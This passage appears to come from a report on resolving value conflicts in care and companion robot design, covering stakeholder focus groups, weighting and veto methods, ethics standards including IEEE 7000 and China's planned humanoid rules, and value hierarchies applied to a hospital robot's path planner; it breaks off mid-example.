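Sorell and Draper rejected putting safety first. Most risks involve minor harm, or harm that a person can tolerate and survive, and a robot that guarded against all of it would leave its user little to decide. They made an exception for threats of death or serious injury. For example, a robot should not carry out a suicidal request, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. In other disputes, they generally placed the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule the older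 person.

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) then took their ranking to 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 older people, family carers and paid carers. One scenario concerned Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, and he does not want it to alert his daughters-in-law. Recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection.

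Participants mostly put autonomy first in the other scenarios, but in every group the predominant view was that the robot should summon help for Louis even if he did not want it. They favoured an alert that he could delay, to give himself time to get up, but could not switch off. He might also choose who received it. One paid carer suggested that the robot send the alert after ten minutes without movement, but the groups did not agree on the timing. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

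The groups also approached disputes differently. Older people looked for compromises, family carers relied on persuasion, and paid carers spoke of negotiation but seemed less willing to concede. One paid carer would have told Louis that the alert was "the bare minimum" if he wanted support to stay at home, and he can hardly negotiate freely with someone who can withdraw that support.

Draper and Sorell also support an agreement on the robot's rules before it enters the home, with trial periods and a right to stop cooperating. Such an agreement respects autonomy if the person has a real choice. One participant said she was assuming that nobody had told the woman in the scenario to accept the robot or go into care.

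These findings support the ranking less strongly than the number of participants suggests. Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios around their own six values, and they accept that this almost certainly biased the results. They also declined to count opinions, so nobody can tell how large the majorities were.

A fixed priority lets residents and staff know beforehand what the robot will do. Its weakness is the exception for "serious harm". If that includes any fall that might break a hip, safety will take priority in almost every dispute about a frail person's movements. Sorell and Draper also limit their framework to people with near-complete cognitive functioning, which excludes many of the residents the guide robot would escort.

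### A veto for strong objections

Value dams let a small group stop a feature. According to *About VSD*, a page on value sensitive design's own website that quotes a 2026 text by Friedman and Hendry, designers first remove every option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. These objections are the dams. Designers then favour the remaining options that a good percentage of people find appealing, which are called value flows. Course material from the University of Washington traces this procedure to a project at a large software company, where researchers used it to turn data on users' views into decisions about the features of a system for shared work.

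At the nursing home, a dam would have protected the three relatives who disliked giving the robot information about their families. They made up only 13 per cent of the participants, so a vote could have overruled them. A dam would have blocked the feature that used this information, and the robot could still have made conversation without it. Vetoes work best in cases like this, where the objectors stand to lose something serious and everyone else loses little.

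The walk back is a harder case. If two caregivers strongly oppose unaccompanied walks, a dam removes that option, and staff have overruled the residents about the residents' own bodies. If some residents object just as strongly to a compulsory escort, a second dam removes that option too, and the team has nothing left to build. The procedure also depends on how strongly people object, regardless of whether they have good reasons. A relative who fears for her privacy has the same power to block an option as a colleague who simply dislikes robots.

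A team also needs to put a number on "a small percentage". Among 23 participants, one person is more than 4 per cent, so a threshold of 4 per cent would give each participant a veto, including the therapist who would deny the robot all health information. The team should set the threshold before collecting answers, and it could reserve the veto for people whose own lives the feature affects.

### Numerical weights

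Weighting combines each group's judgments of how much the values matter relative to one another. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common version, people compare values two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. The industry experts who ranked autonomy low among the social values of care robots used this process. Zhong and Schmiedel report that caregivers and care recipients had supplied the list of values in focus groups, but the industry experts decided the order.

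In this invented example, two groups weigh safety, autonomy and privacy for the walk back. Group 1 weights them 4:2:1 and group 2 weights them 1:4:2. For each value, the team takes the geometric mean of the two groups' weights, which is the square root of their product. It then divides each mean by the total of the three means, 6.24, so that the final weights add up to one.

| Value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Geometric mean | Combined weight |
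|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.45 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.23 |

An ordinary average of the comparisons would give contradictory results. Group 1 thinks safety is twice as important as autonomy, and group 2 thinks it is a quarter as important. The average of 2 and 0.25 is 1.125, which puts safety slightly ahead. If the team instead asks how important autonomy is relative to safety, the answers are 0.5 and 4, and their average of 2.25 puts autonomy far ahead. The geometric mean gives 0.71 for safety relative to autonomy and 1.41 for autonomy relative to safety. These are reciprocals, so they express the same judgment.

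The combined weights are calculated correctly but are misleading, because they rank autonomy first, safety second and privacy third, an order that neither group holds. Group 1 put safety first and group 2 put it last. Two groups that agreed on 2.00, 2.83 and 1.41 would have produced the same combined weights, so a manager who sees only the last column cannot tell whether the groups agreed or disagreed about safety. The team should publish each group's weights next to the combined ones and treat a gap this wide as a conflict it still has to resolve.

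The combined weights also depend on how much each group counts. If the team counts group 1 twice, perhaps because caregivers are held responsible for accidents, safety and autonomy tie at 0.40 and privacy drops to 0.20. The team cannot settle by calculation whether caregivers deserve the extra influence. A single weight for safety also doesn't distinguish a bruise from a broken hip, and Sorell and Draper's whole ranking depends on that distinction.

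Weights are still useful for checking how firm a decision is. If the team would choose the same design under every plausible set of weights, it can make that choice without settling the disagreement about values.

### Whether VSD can justify the answer

Even if all 23 participants had put safety before autonomy, a resident who wanted to walk back alone could still ask why their preference should bind her. She would be challenging the view, put forward in an article on Robohub, that asking stakeholders is the best way to decide a care robot's rules. One reason it gives is that users' acceptance will determine whether such robots fulfil their promise. Acceptance matters to a maker, but people can accept a robot that treats some of them badly.

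The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this objection to VSD in general. According to *Expanding Care-Centered Value Sensitive Design*, her criticism is that the method has no clear way to separate general moral values from what stakeholders merely prefer, so it often cannot justify putting one value before another. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren have likewise argued that VSD needs ethical commitments. Yetim draws on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it in open discussion. He finds that VSD lacks explicit methods for reaching legitimate decisions, including decisions about who counts as a stakeholder.

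The objection holds for rankings and vote counts but is weaker against interviews, in which people also give reasons. For example, if a caregiver says that some residents cannot judge danger, others can check that claim. Someone must still decide which reasons are good, and defenders of the method have offered three ways to do that.

One way to settle these conflicts is to adopt an ethical theory. Sorell and Draper's argument from equal treatment shows the benefit, since it gives Louis's daughters-in-law a reason to respect his choices that does not depend on a poll. But theories disagree. One that judges actions by their consequences could favour an escort if it prevented enough injuries, while one based on respect for persons could forbid it for anyone able to decide for themselves. The maker then has to defend its choice of theory to residents and staff who did not choose it.

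Adopting care ethics, as van Wynsberghe does, gives a team values that suit the setting, but those values can still conflict. On the walk back, responsibility and competence seem to favour an escort, while reciprocity favours listening to a resident who declines one. Care ethics can yield a firm verdict with further argument. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, starts from care ethics, treats autonomy as something people exercise through their relationships, and concludes that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically. That is stricter than the view of Draper and Sorell's participants, who wanted an alert that Louis could not switch off. Liedo's conclusion depends on an account of autonomy and paternalism, and a list of care values alone would not have produced it.

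*Expanding Care-Centered Value Sensitive Design* applies Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel's approach to care robots. The approach draws values from three sources. Designers take values to promote, such as good health, from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. They take values to respect, such as autonomy, fairness and the avoidance of harm, from the European Commission's expert group on AI. The third source is the context in which people will use the robot. Designers treat the values to respect as constraints and pursue the values to promote as far as those constraints allow.

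This structure settles some conflicts. When a resident refuses therapy, her health is a value to promote and her autonomy is a value to respect, so the robot should accept her refusal, as the nursing-home participants also concluded. If the team counts a privacy breach as harm, privacy also comes before entertaining conversation. But on the walk back, autonomy and the avoidance of harm are both constraints, and the approach does not rank them. The original objection also applies to its official lists. Umbrello and van de Poel defend the UN goals as a good approximation of what people collectively believe to be valuable, which is still a report of what people value, though it covers far more people than researchers could interview in any nursing home.

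The walk back therefore depends on whether each resident can judge the danger. Sorell and Draper assume that she can, but the caregivers who objected were thinking of residents who cannot. A nurse who knows the resident could assess this before the robot's first visit and review it when her health changes. The team could then give priority to autonomy for residents who understand the risk and require a human escort for those who do not. It would still have to decide how much understanding is enough, and it should record its reasons so that a resident or her family can challenge them.

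## Reaching agreement between organisations

The nursing home in Zhong and Schmiedel's study could let a nurse who knows each resident decide who can walk unaccompanied. A maker that sells the same guide robot to 400 homes has never met the residents and has to choose one set of default settings. It also has to deal with organisations that took no part in the original discussions in Switzerland, and whose requirements the participants there never agreed to. An insurer that pays for broken hips might want a record of every refused escort, a care chain might want whatever saves the most staff time, and a government needs a rule that still works in a badly run home.

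Without common definitions, buyers cannot compare robots. Two makers may both advertise that their robots respect privacy, even though one maker's robot encrypts its recordings and the other's makes none. A common minimum standard would also protect people who have no say in the purchase, such as residents who move into a care home after it has bought the robot.

Agreement can help makers too. Suppose that two makers each sell 50 companion robots a month, and that both robots plead with users to keep talking. If only one maker removes the pleading, its sales fall to 35 and its rival's rise to 65. If both remove it, each still sells 50. Neither maker acts alone because it would lose 15 sales a month, although neither would lose any if they acted together. A voluntary agreement solves the problem only if the rival joins or if buyers insist on it.

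### Statements of principle

Organisations can agree most quickly by signing a short list of principles. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), compiled by the roboticist Alan Winfield, contains more than 20 such lists, starting with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Most concern AI in general, but the Principles of Robotics are more relevant to social robots. British researchers drafted them in 2010 under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Under these principles, people, not robots, are responsible for what robots do. The fourth principle is that robots should not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and that their "machine nature should be transparent".

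In *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) point out that that sentence does not define deceptive behaviour or specify who should determine whether a user is vulnerable, or how. They prefer to treat every user as vulnerable, with extra safeguards for groups that need them. The robot seal Paro, for example, gives comfort partly because it behaves like an animal, and a care home could call that deception, therapy or both without contradicting the principle.

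Only the people who drafted the EPSRC list had to agree to it. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, required wider agreement for its 2017 Asilomar principles and kept only those that at least 90 per cent of the participants at its conference supported. But the institute chose the participants, and care home residents had no vote under either procedure.

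The lists reflect the interests of the organisations that wrote them. Intel's recommendations in the round-up begin with fostering innovation, while the trade union federation UNI Global Union asks for a "just transition" for workers and for AI without a gender. IBM wants AI to follow the norms and values of the "user group", which leaves out a user's relatives and visitors. Yet the headings overlap heavily. Accountability, privacy and transparency appear in many of the lists, and a maker could sign most of the lists without changing its robot.

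Governments have produced lists as well. *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research* (2023), by Jesse de Pagter of TU Wien, traces the European Union's list. In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts, whose 2019 guidelines named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Commission later drew on them for its AI legislation. De Pagter also shows that the EU, in its strategy, treated trustworthiness as a way to stand out from foreign competitors. A government with that aim has a reason to favour principles that sound demanding but that its own industry can meet.

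### IEEE 7000 applied to a companion robot

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering association, published IEEE 7000-2021 after five years of work. It is a process standard, which sets out how a company should work but not what the product must do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Value-based engineering is a practical version of the standard and is associated mainly with the Viennese researcher Sarah Spiekermann.

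A tabletop robot might keep an 80-year-old woman company, start conversations with her, and tell her daughter every evening that all is well. When the robot cannot handle a situation, an employee in a call centre could speak through it.

The maker first describes how and where the robot will work, whom it will affect, what the law requires and how much control the maker has over its partners. The last point is easy to overlook. If the supplier of the robot's language model keeps conversations to train its own systems, the maker cannot promise the woman confidentiality until it renegotiates the contract or switches supplier.

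The team then looks for values from several ethical perspectives. Using utilitarianism, they consider benefits and harms. The woman has company and the daughter worries less, but a visiting friend may not know that the robot is listening. Using virtue ethics, they consider the woman's character. After years with a listener that never needs anything, she might lose patience with friends who need something from her. Using duty ethics, they consider obligations, such as not misleading someone who relies on you. Finally, they consider the local culture. Where people expect adult children to visit often, the evening message may give the daughter a reason to stay away.

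The team groups these effects under values, such as companionship, honesty, privacy and family ties, and ranks the groups by priority. Senior managers have to take part and endorse the result, so that engineers are not left defending values the company never intended to pay for. The company records the values in a register and publishes its ethical policy.

The team uses the ranked values to derive what the standard calls ethical value requirements. For honesty, one requirement might be that the woman can always tell whether she is talking to a machine or a person. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the robot, such as a rule that call-centre staff must never join a conversation unannounced.

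Finally, the team analyses what could defeat each requirement. A low-risk system needs only an analysis of threats, while a high-risk one needs a fuller impact assessment. In this example, the employee's voice might sound like the robot's, or the woman might forget an announcement made ten minutes earlier. The team could give the robot a distinct voice and add a light that stays on while an employee is connected. Anyone reading the documents can see that the light serves the value of honesty.

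Much of value-based engineering resembles value sensitive design. It helps organisations deal with each other because makers who have never met can follow the same steps, and a buyer can ask each of them for the same documents. But two makers can follow every step and still make opposite decisions. One might rank companionship first and let its robot say that it missed the user, while the other ranks honesty first and forbids this. Value-based engineering asks companies to be willing to abandon an investment if they cannot resolve the ethical problems, but each company judges for itself when it has reached that point.

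### Standards for the robot itself

Other standards deal directly with the machine. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. The maker identifies ethical hazards, which are possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm, then estimates and reduces the risk from each. These hazards include deception and anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a robot as a person. Van Maris and colleagues credit the first edition with suggesting remedies as well as naming concerns, but they found a guideline for deception and none for anthropomorphism. BS 8611 is only a guide, so a maker can ignore its recommendations without failing a test.

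ISO 13482, from 2014, is stricter and narrower. It sets safety requirements for three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that assist the body and machines that carry people. It mainly addresses physical harm from causes such as collisions, falls, batteries and wrong decisions by the robot. The physical requirements would not stop a companion robot from begging its owner not to switch it off. The standard excludes toys and medical devices, so some social robots for children or patients fall outside it. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more generally.

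IEEE 7001-2021 comes closest to giving buyers a way to compare robots. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels involve manuals and training. At level 3, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get a short answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. A care home could require level 3 for users in its invitation to tender and reject any robot that falls short. The standard does not set the level a robot should reach, so buyers or regulators have to choose it.

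Older safety standards do not fully cover humanoid robots, because a two-legged machine may fall on somebody when it loses power. ISO experts are drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. In 2025, an IEEE study group on humanoids recommended work on classification, stability and human-robot interaction. Most of this work concerns the robots' physical behaviour rather than their conversation.

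| Document | What it covers | Who decides, and by what rule |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC principles | General duties of designers and users | The researchers who drafted them agreed among themselves |
| IEEE 7000 and 7001 | The company's process; levels of transparency | A working group drafts, then at least 75 per cent of the ballot group must vote and 75 per cent of the votes must approve |
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards | A BSI committee seeks consensus after public comment |
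| ISO 13482 | Safety of personal care robots | Two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against |

These bodies reach consensus when no important interested party keeps objecting on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. A party with no representative on the committee cannot object.

### China's move from an appeal to a planned standard

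In 2026 China moved within five months from a voluntary appeal on companion robots to plans for a mandatory standard. On 30 June the robot maker UBTech launched the U1, a series of lifelike, full-size humanoids for emotional support and everyday companionship. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) reports that UBTech sells male and female versions, only to adults, and that people argued online about whether such machines relieve loneliness or threaten human relationships.

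Four days later, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation issued a joint initiative. According to Yicai's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展 两协会联合倡议* (2026), they asked companies to build safety and ethics into design, development, advertising and use, to protect personal information and to prevent injuries. They also called for more investment in core technology and a more competitive industry. The initiative mentions advertising, which most lists of principles leave out, but contains no limit that an inspector could measure.

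General wording is easy to accept. 王 (2026) reported in *北京人形机器人创新中心发布关于规范和引导情感陪伴人形机器人发展的倡议响应* that the Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre declared its complete agreement the same day. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported that UBTech described its robots as companions that are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners" and added that national policy encouraged this use. By then UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders, over ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. If every buyer went ahead, those orders would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan at the price of the cheapest model, 119,800 yuan.

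The Ministry of Science and Technology then issued more specific guidelines for research and development on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists their main provisions. Robots should be prominently marked as robots and must not imitate human identity in ways that could cause mistakes. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

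Two days later the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on ethics. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists the planned requirements. A robot would have to continuously indicate that it is a robot, get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. It could not induce emotional dependence in anyone, whereas the science ministry had singled out vulnerable groups. The plan also divides duties among developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers, so a care provider would have its own obligations.

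The ministry is consulting on its plan to write the standard, and the final text could differ. Much of the standard's effect will depend on its definitions. For example, if "intimate physical contact" includes lifting someone out of bed, a care robot would need the person's confirmation every morning, which some residents with dementia could not give.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on reasons

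A ministry, a manufacturer and a care home are unlikely to share a moral theory, but two accounts from political and legal philosophy explain how they can still agree.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the principles for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and companies are not citizens with moral outlooks, so his idea applies to them only by analogy. It still provides a useful test, which is whether an organisation would keep to the rule if its bargaining position improved.

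Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, observed in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for the decision, without settling which deeper theory supports it. Sunstein thought this saved time and let everyone keep their fundamental beliefs. But such an agreement can be unjust, and it gives little guidance when a new kind of case arrives. He also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it means in particular cases.

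The rule that a robot must not pass as human is a good candidate for the first kind of agreement. The EPSRC's drafters and both Chinese ministries support versions of it. Supporters can have different reasons for the rule. A philosopher may think deception is disrespectful, a care manager may want to avoid frightening confused residents, and a maker may fear lawsuits. All three can check whether a robot complies in the same way, by asking people who have met it what they think it is.

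Rawls's test is harder to pass. A maker that discloses that its robot is a robot only because regulators insist has accepted a truce, and so fails the test. If lifelike robots sell better, it will look for the least noticeable label that the rule allows. The wording of the Chinese plan may allow this. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, citing Global Times, that a robot would have to keep saying what it is while it is running. But 周 and 张 use the verb 提示, which can also mean "indicate", so a permanent light or badge might be enough.

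The agreement also covers only whether people might mistake a robot for a person, and the parties still disagree about whether a robot may pretend to have feelings. When the company behind the home robot Jibo was about to shut down its servers, the robot told its owners that its time with them had been a pleasure. Nobody mistook Jibo for a person, so it complied with the rule. Van Maris and colleagues object that the farewell implied understanding and feelings that the robot did not have. They propose that social robots should not imitate human social behaviour at all, and should use "I" only for practical statements such as "I will bring you a glass of water". UBTech could easily label the U1 as a robot, but it could hardly accept these restrictions on a companion.

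"A robot must respect dignity" belongs to Sunstein's other category, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. The Asilomar principles call for compatibility with human dignity, which almost anyone would endorse. But when a resident wets the bed and needs help, one daughter may think dignity requires a machine, so that no stranger sees her mother. Another may think it requires a person, because a machine would treat her mother like an object. The daughters agree that dignity matters, but an engineer cannot satisfy them both with the same robot.

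Organisations also use the word "dignity" for different dangers. Stan reports that China's industry ministry fears for dignity when emotional bonds between people and robots become distorted. In the study of the home robot Dori, the dispute about dignity was over a camera in the bathroom. A maker could address the ministry's concern by adding an emotion switch and still leave the camera running.

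Before signing anything, a committee can find out which kind of agreement it has by giving each member the same borderline cases and asking for a verdict on each, without reasons. For the first rule, the cases might include a lifelike face with a small badge, a robot's voice on the telephone and a robot that says it was lonely. The committee can write a requirement where the verdicts match, but it should record any disagreements in the text, because otherwise each maker will choose the reading that suits it. An abstract commitment to dignity can still be useful, since people can appeal to it when a new problem arises, but it cannot serve as a common minimum.

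### Cultural differences in what people want

Many of the differences between verdicts may be cultural, though the evidence for simple national stereotypes is poor. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people from seven countries. Despite Japan's reputation for loving robots, the Japanese respondents were not especially positive, and they worried about robots' influence on society and about emotional interaction with them. The sample included many owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so it does not represent any country's population, and attitudes may have changed a lot since then. Still, a committee might be making a mistake if it relaxed its rules on attachment for the Japanese market because of the stereotype.

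Culture can also affect how people want a robot to speak. Rau, Li and Li (2009) compared 16 Chinese and 16 German participants who received recommendations from a robot. The Chinese participants were more willing to accept advice that the robot gave indirectly. The result is only suggestive with so few people, but it matters for proactive prompts because a reminder that seems polite in one place may seem evasive in another.

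Differences within one place can be just as large. In the Dubai survey, acceptance of robots that look almost exactly like people varied widely between groups in the city, so a national setting for "human-like appearance" would suit many residents badly.

These studies mostly measure attitudes and reactions to robots. They do not establish what people value, let alone what they would insist on after living with a robot. They do suggest that an international standard can require that people be able to tell what the robot is and refuse its suggestions, while local designers decide on its voice, manners and forms of address.

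This division fails when local custom conflicts with the minimum. In some families everyone expects a son or daughter to decide for an ageing parent, and a robot that obeys the parent may seem rude to all of them. Under Microsoft's 2018 guidelines for chatbots, which Robohub also lists, designers should respect relevant cultural norms. If those norms include the family's authority, the parent loses the right to refuse that the international standard was meant to guarantee. A committee has to decide whether the custom or the standard takes priority, and research on attitudes cannot settle that question.

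### Who sits on the committees

People who live with care robots rarely write the standards for them. Committee work is usually unpaid and involves years of meetings and drafts in technical language. A large company can treat this as part of an engineer's job, but a care worker would have to give up shifts, and a resident with dementia would need a great deal of help to take part. Small manufacturers and poorer countries face similar obstacles. ISO and BSI also sell their standards, although IEEE has made its standards 7000 and 7001 free.

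The experts who take part often know one another. Winfield helped to write the EPSRC principles, belonged to the group behind BS 8611 and chaired the one behind IEEE 7001. Few people know the subject better than he does, and his involvement has probably made the documents more consistent. But the three agreements also reflect some of the same opinions, so a maker should not count them as independent evidence of what society wants.

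De Pagter notes that lobbyists and academic experts can strongly affect which issues policymakers see as problems. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. The following year 156 experts in AI and robotics published an open letter against the idea. Their objections were reasonable, since the proposal overestimated what robots could do. People who receive care from robots have no comparable way to influence policymakers.

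The connections are even closer in China. IT之家's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展，两协会联合倡议* (2026) reports that the Committee of 100, which issued the July appeal, was formed in 2023 under the industry ministry's guidance and led the writing of a framework for humanoid standards in 2025. Stan reports that UBTech and its competitors Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the planned ethics standard. The ministry allowed a week, from 3 to 9 December, for comments on the plan. That is hardly long enough for a care home that wants to ask its residents, though a company with a legal department could respond in time. Chinese procedure provides for another consultation once a draft exists.

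A company with a seat on such a committee learns early what it will have to build and can argue for tests that its current product already passes. It can also support requirements that only large firms can afford to meet. UBTech's stake is unusually clear, because it sells emotional companionship and the planned standard would restrict such companionship when it is "excessive". Van Maris and colleagues point out that people who are attached to a robot find it more usable and intend to use it more, so attachment is good for marketing. The definition of "excessive" will therefore affect sales.

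None of this proves that the companies have weakened the standard. The plan already contains limits they might have preferred to avoid, and a committee without engineers could easily demand something impossible. The committee should publish its members' employers and the changes each member proposed, so that outsiders can see who asked for what. It could also pay care workers, relatives and older people to attend, and take the draft to those who cannot attend.

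Draper and Sorell's focus groups show that such consultation can change the resulting standard. Philosophers and engineers working alone might have written one that let Louis, the man who falls about once a week, switch off the robot's alert, but the groups mostly wanted the robot to call for help anyway.

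## Turning agreed values into a robot's behaviour

A care home, a robot maker and a group of relatives may agree that the guide robot should respect a resident's refusal, but an engineer cannot program this without knowing which words count as a refusal, how often the robot may ask again and what it should do afterwards. If nobody answers these questions, the software's default settings will determine what the robot does.

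### The value hierarchy

In 2013 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy, a systematic way to turn values into specifications. It is a chart with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what people or machines should do, or avoid doing, to respond properly to a value. A design requirement is a property specific enough to build and test. Delft Design for Values (2018), a university institute, describes van de Poel's example of chicken farming, in which animal welfare is a value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area for each hen is a requirement.

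Autonomy is harder to measure than floor area. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, derives norms such as supporting users' autonomy and not steering their decisions. It then requires the system to always show the available options, describe the alternatives and set out their pros and cons. A team working on the guide robot could similarly derive from autonomy the norm that the robot must not wear down a resident who has refused. It might then require the robot to explain the session's purpose once after a first refusal, and to leave after a second without mentioning the appointment again that day.

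Designers can read the chart downward to make each value more specific, or upward to find out why a requirement exists, such as why the robot has to leave. A requirement with no norm above it may be just an engineering habit, or it may show that the chart lacks a value.

In slides for KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel separates conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it precise enough to guide action in a particular context. Specifying autonomy for a nursing home robot, unlike defining it, requires knowledge of the home. For example, designers need to know how residents and therapists deal with refusals before they can sensibly set the number of reminders.

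The chart does not prove that its steps are correct. IoF2020 describes the move from one layer to the next as translation rather than deduction, and another team could start from autonomy and allow only one attempt, or three. Van de Poel requires each norm to be an appropriate response to the value and the norms together to be sufficient, but people can disagree about whether a chart meets these conditions. At the Swiss nursing home, every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage someone who refused, so the number of attempts is a decision about values even though it looks like a technical setting. A team should therefore show the people it interviewed the finished requirements as well as the list of values.

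### Attentiveness in a care-robot company

Landuyt tried the hierarchy with working engineers while writing his thesis as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch firm of 10 to 20 professionals with a background in nuclear technology and remote control. He adapted care-centred VSD for Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms, which would carry goods through hospital and care-home corridors. Tiago is a porter, not a social robot, but the guide robot would meet the same people in the same corridors, and its designers would face the same choices about movement.

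Landuyt interviewed four engineers and spent time in a care home, where he observed a partner project's interviews and asked nurses and movement therapists his own questions. One engineer called attentiveness "a trigger", meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sends an alarm. Care staff used "attentiveness" to mean reading a person's body and noticing small signs. "You can't see that on a robot," a nurse said. On responsiveness, an engineer described a button that clicks when pressed, while a nurse described patients who start talking back.

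These views come from a few people around one company, and Landuyt does not present them as typical of either profession. They still show how an agreement can fail without anyone noticing. Everyone at a meeting could agree that the robot should be attentive, and the engineers would then build a bed alarm because that is what they took "attentive" to mean.

Landuyt concludes that the engineers had the moral will but lacked "moral skill", by which he means the tools to translate values into specifications. One engineer said that the ultimate goal was to see whether the robot helped, but he found it hard to allow for the patient's experience during development because he could not measure it as he could a payload. The project lead admitted that the team checked such things at the last moment because it had no structure for doing so earlier.

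He used van de Poel's hierarchy as one of those tools, and took three values through it.

| Value | Norm | Requirement for the robot's navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can tell from the robot's movement what it is about to do | The robot shows its intention in its path, for example by turning before it sets off |
| Attentiveness | The robot gives people priority over objects | The software distinguishes people from objects and gives them more weight as they come closer |
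| Justice | The robot adapts to each setting and distributes burdens fairly | Engineers can switch between settings for a hospital and for a care home |

The right-hand column omits much of what the nurses meant. A robot that weights people by distance treats a resident in pain the same as a healthy visitor who is equally close. Tiago's hardware contributes to the problem because its navigation relied on a laser scanner about 20 centimetres above the floor, which can detect ankles but not faces. Tiago did not use the camera in its head to avoid collisions.

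The design also narrowed responsiveness to predictable movement. Landuyt defines responsiveness as the patient's perception that a caregiver has reacted to a need. A bus that signals before turning is predictable but does not respond to anyone's needs. By van de Poel's conditions, predictable movement may be an appropriate way to pursue the value, but it is hardly sufficient. A maker that has built only predictable movement into its robot should describe it as predictable and leave "responsive" at the top of the chart as unfinished work.

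### From predictable movement to a path planner

A path planner is software that chooses a robot's route and speed. Tiago's standard planner came from Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. It looks for movements that are safe and make progress, but when a person blocks the way, the robot tends to stop or turn on the spot. People nearby then have to guess what it will do next.

Landuyt replaced it with a planner based on social momentum, a method by the roboticist Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both to the other. They avoid this if one commits early to a side, and the method rewards a robot for doing the same. The planner uses the positions and velocities of the robot and a person to calculate a number that is positive if they are passing on one side and negative if on the other. It favours paths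 on which the sign stays the same.

Twenty times a second, the planner generates 250 possible paths and predicts what would happen on each over the next three seconds. It gives each path a single score that combines several aims, and steers towards the path with the lowest score. A path's score is higher if it leaves the robot far from its goal or close to an obstacle, and lower if the robot keeps to its passing side.

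Another problem was that Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives people no warning. To make the robot easier to understand, Landuyt restricted it to moving like an ordinary wheeled vehicle, so that it has to turn towards its new direction, and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second.

Landuyt also had to fix the simulator before he could test any of this. Its human figures appeared on the screen, but the robot's simulated laser did not detect them. A team that hadn't noticed this could have run hundreds of trials of an "attentive" robot that had no information about people. Landuyt wrote a program that passed the figures' positions to the planner. The figures still followed fixed routes and would walk straight into the robot, so his simulations could not show how a person and a robot make way for each other.

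### What the weights in the code mean

The planner's cost function, the formula that gives each path its cost, looks like this in the code:

total cost = 2 × goal cost + passing-side cost + moving-obstacle cost + 5 × fixed-obstacle cost

The passing-side cost has its own weights. For each step where the robot keeps to its side, the code multiplies the size of the momentum number by -11, which lowers the cost. For each step where the robot switches sides, the code adds 10.

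Landuyt found these numbers in software inherited from an earlier project. They were fixed in the program, so nobody could adjust them without editing the code. This matters because engineers usually assemble robots from existing software and adopt its priorities along with its functions. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues describe the same problem in robots that choose between several plans in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (2018). Often the programmer decides which plan has priority, sometimes just by the order of the plans in a file.

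Landuyt goes further and compares the -11 for keeping to a side with the 2 for progress. He concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. An invented example with a simpler formula shows why this does not follow:

cost = 2 × distance left - 11 × consistency

Suppose the robot can take either a direct path, which leaves it closer to its goal, or a yielding path, which keeps it more clearly to one side.

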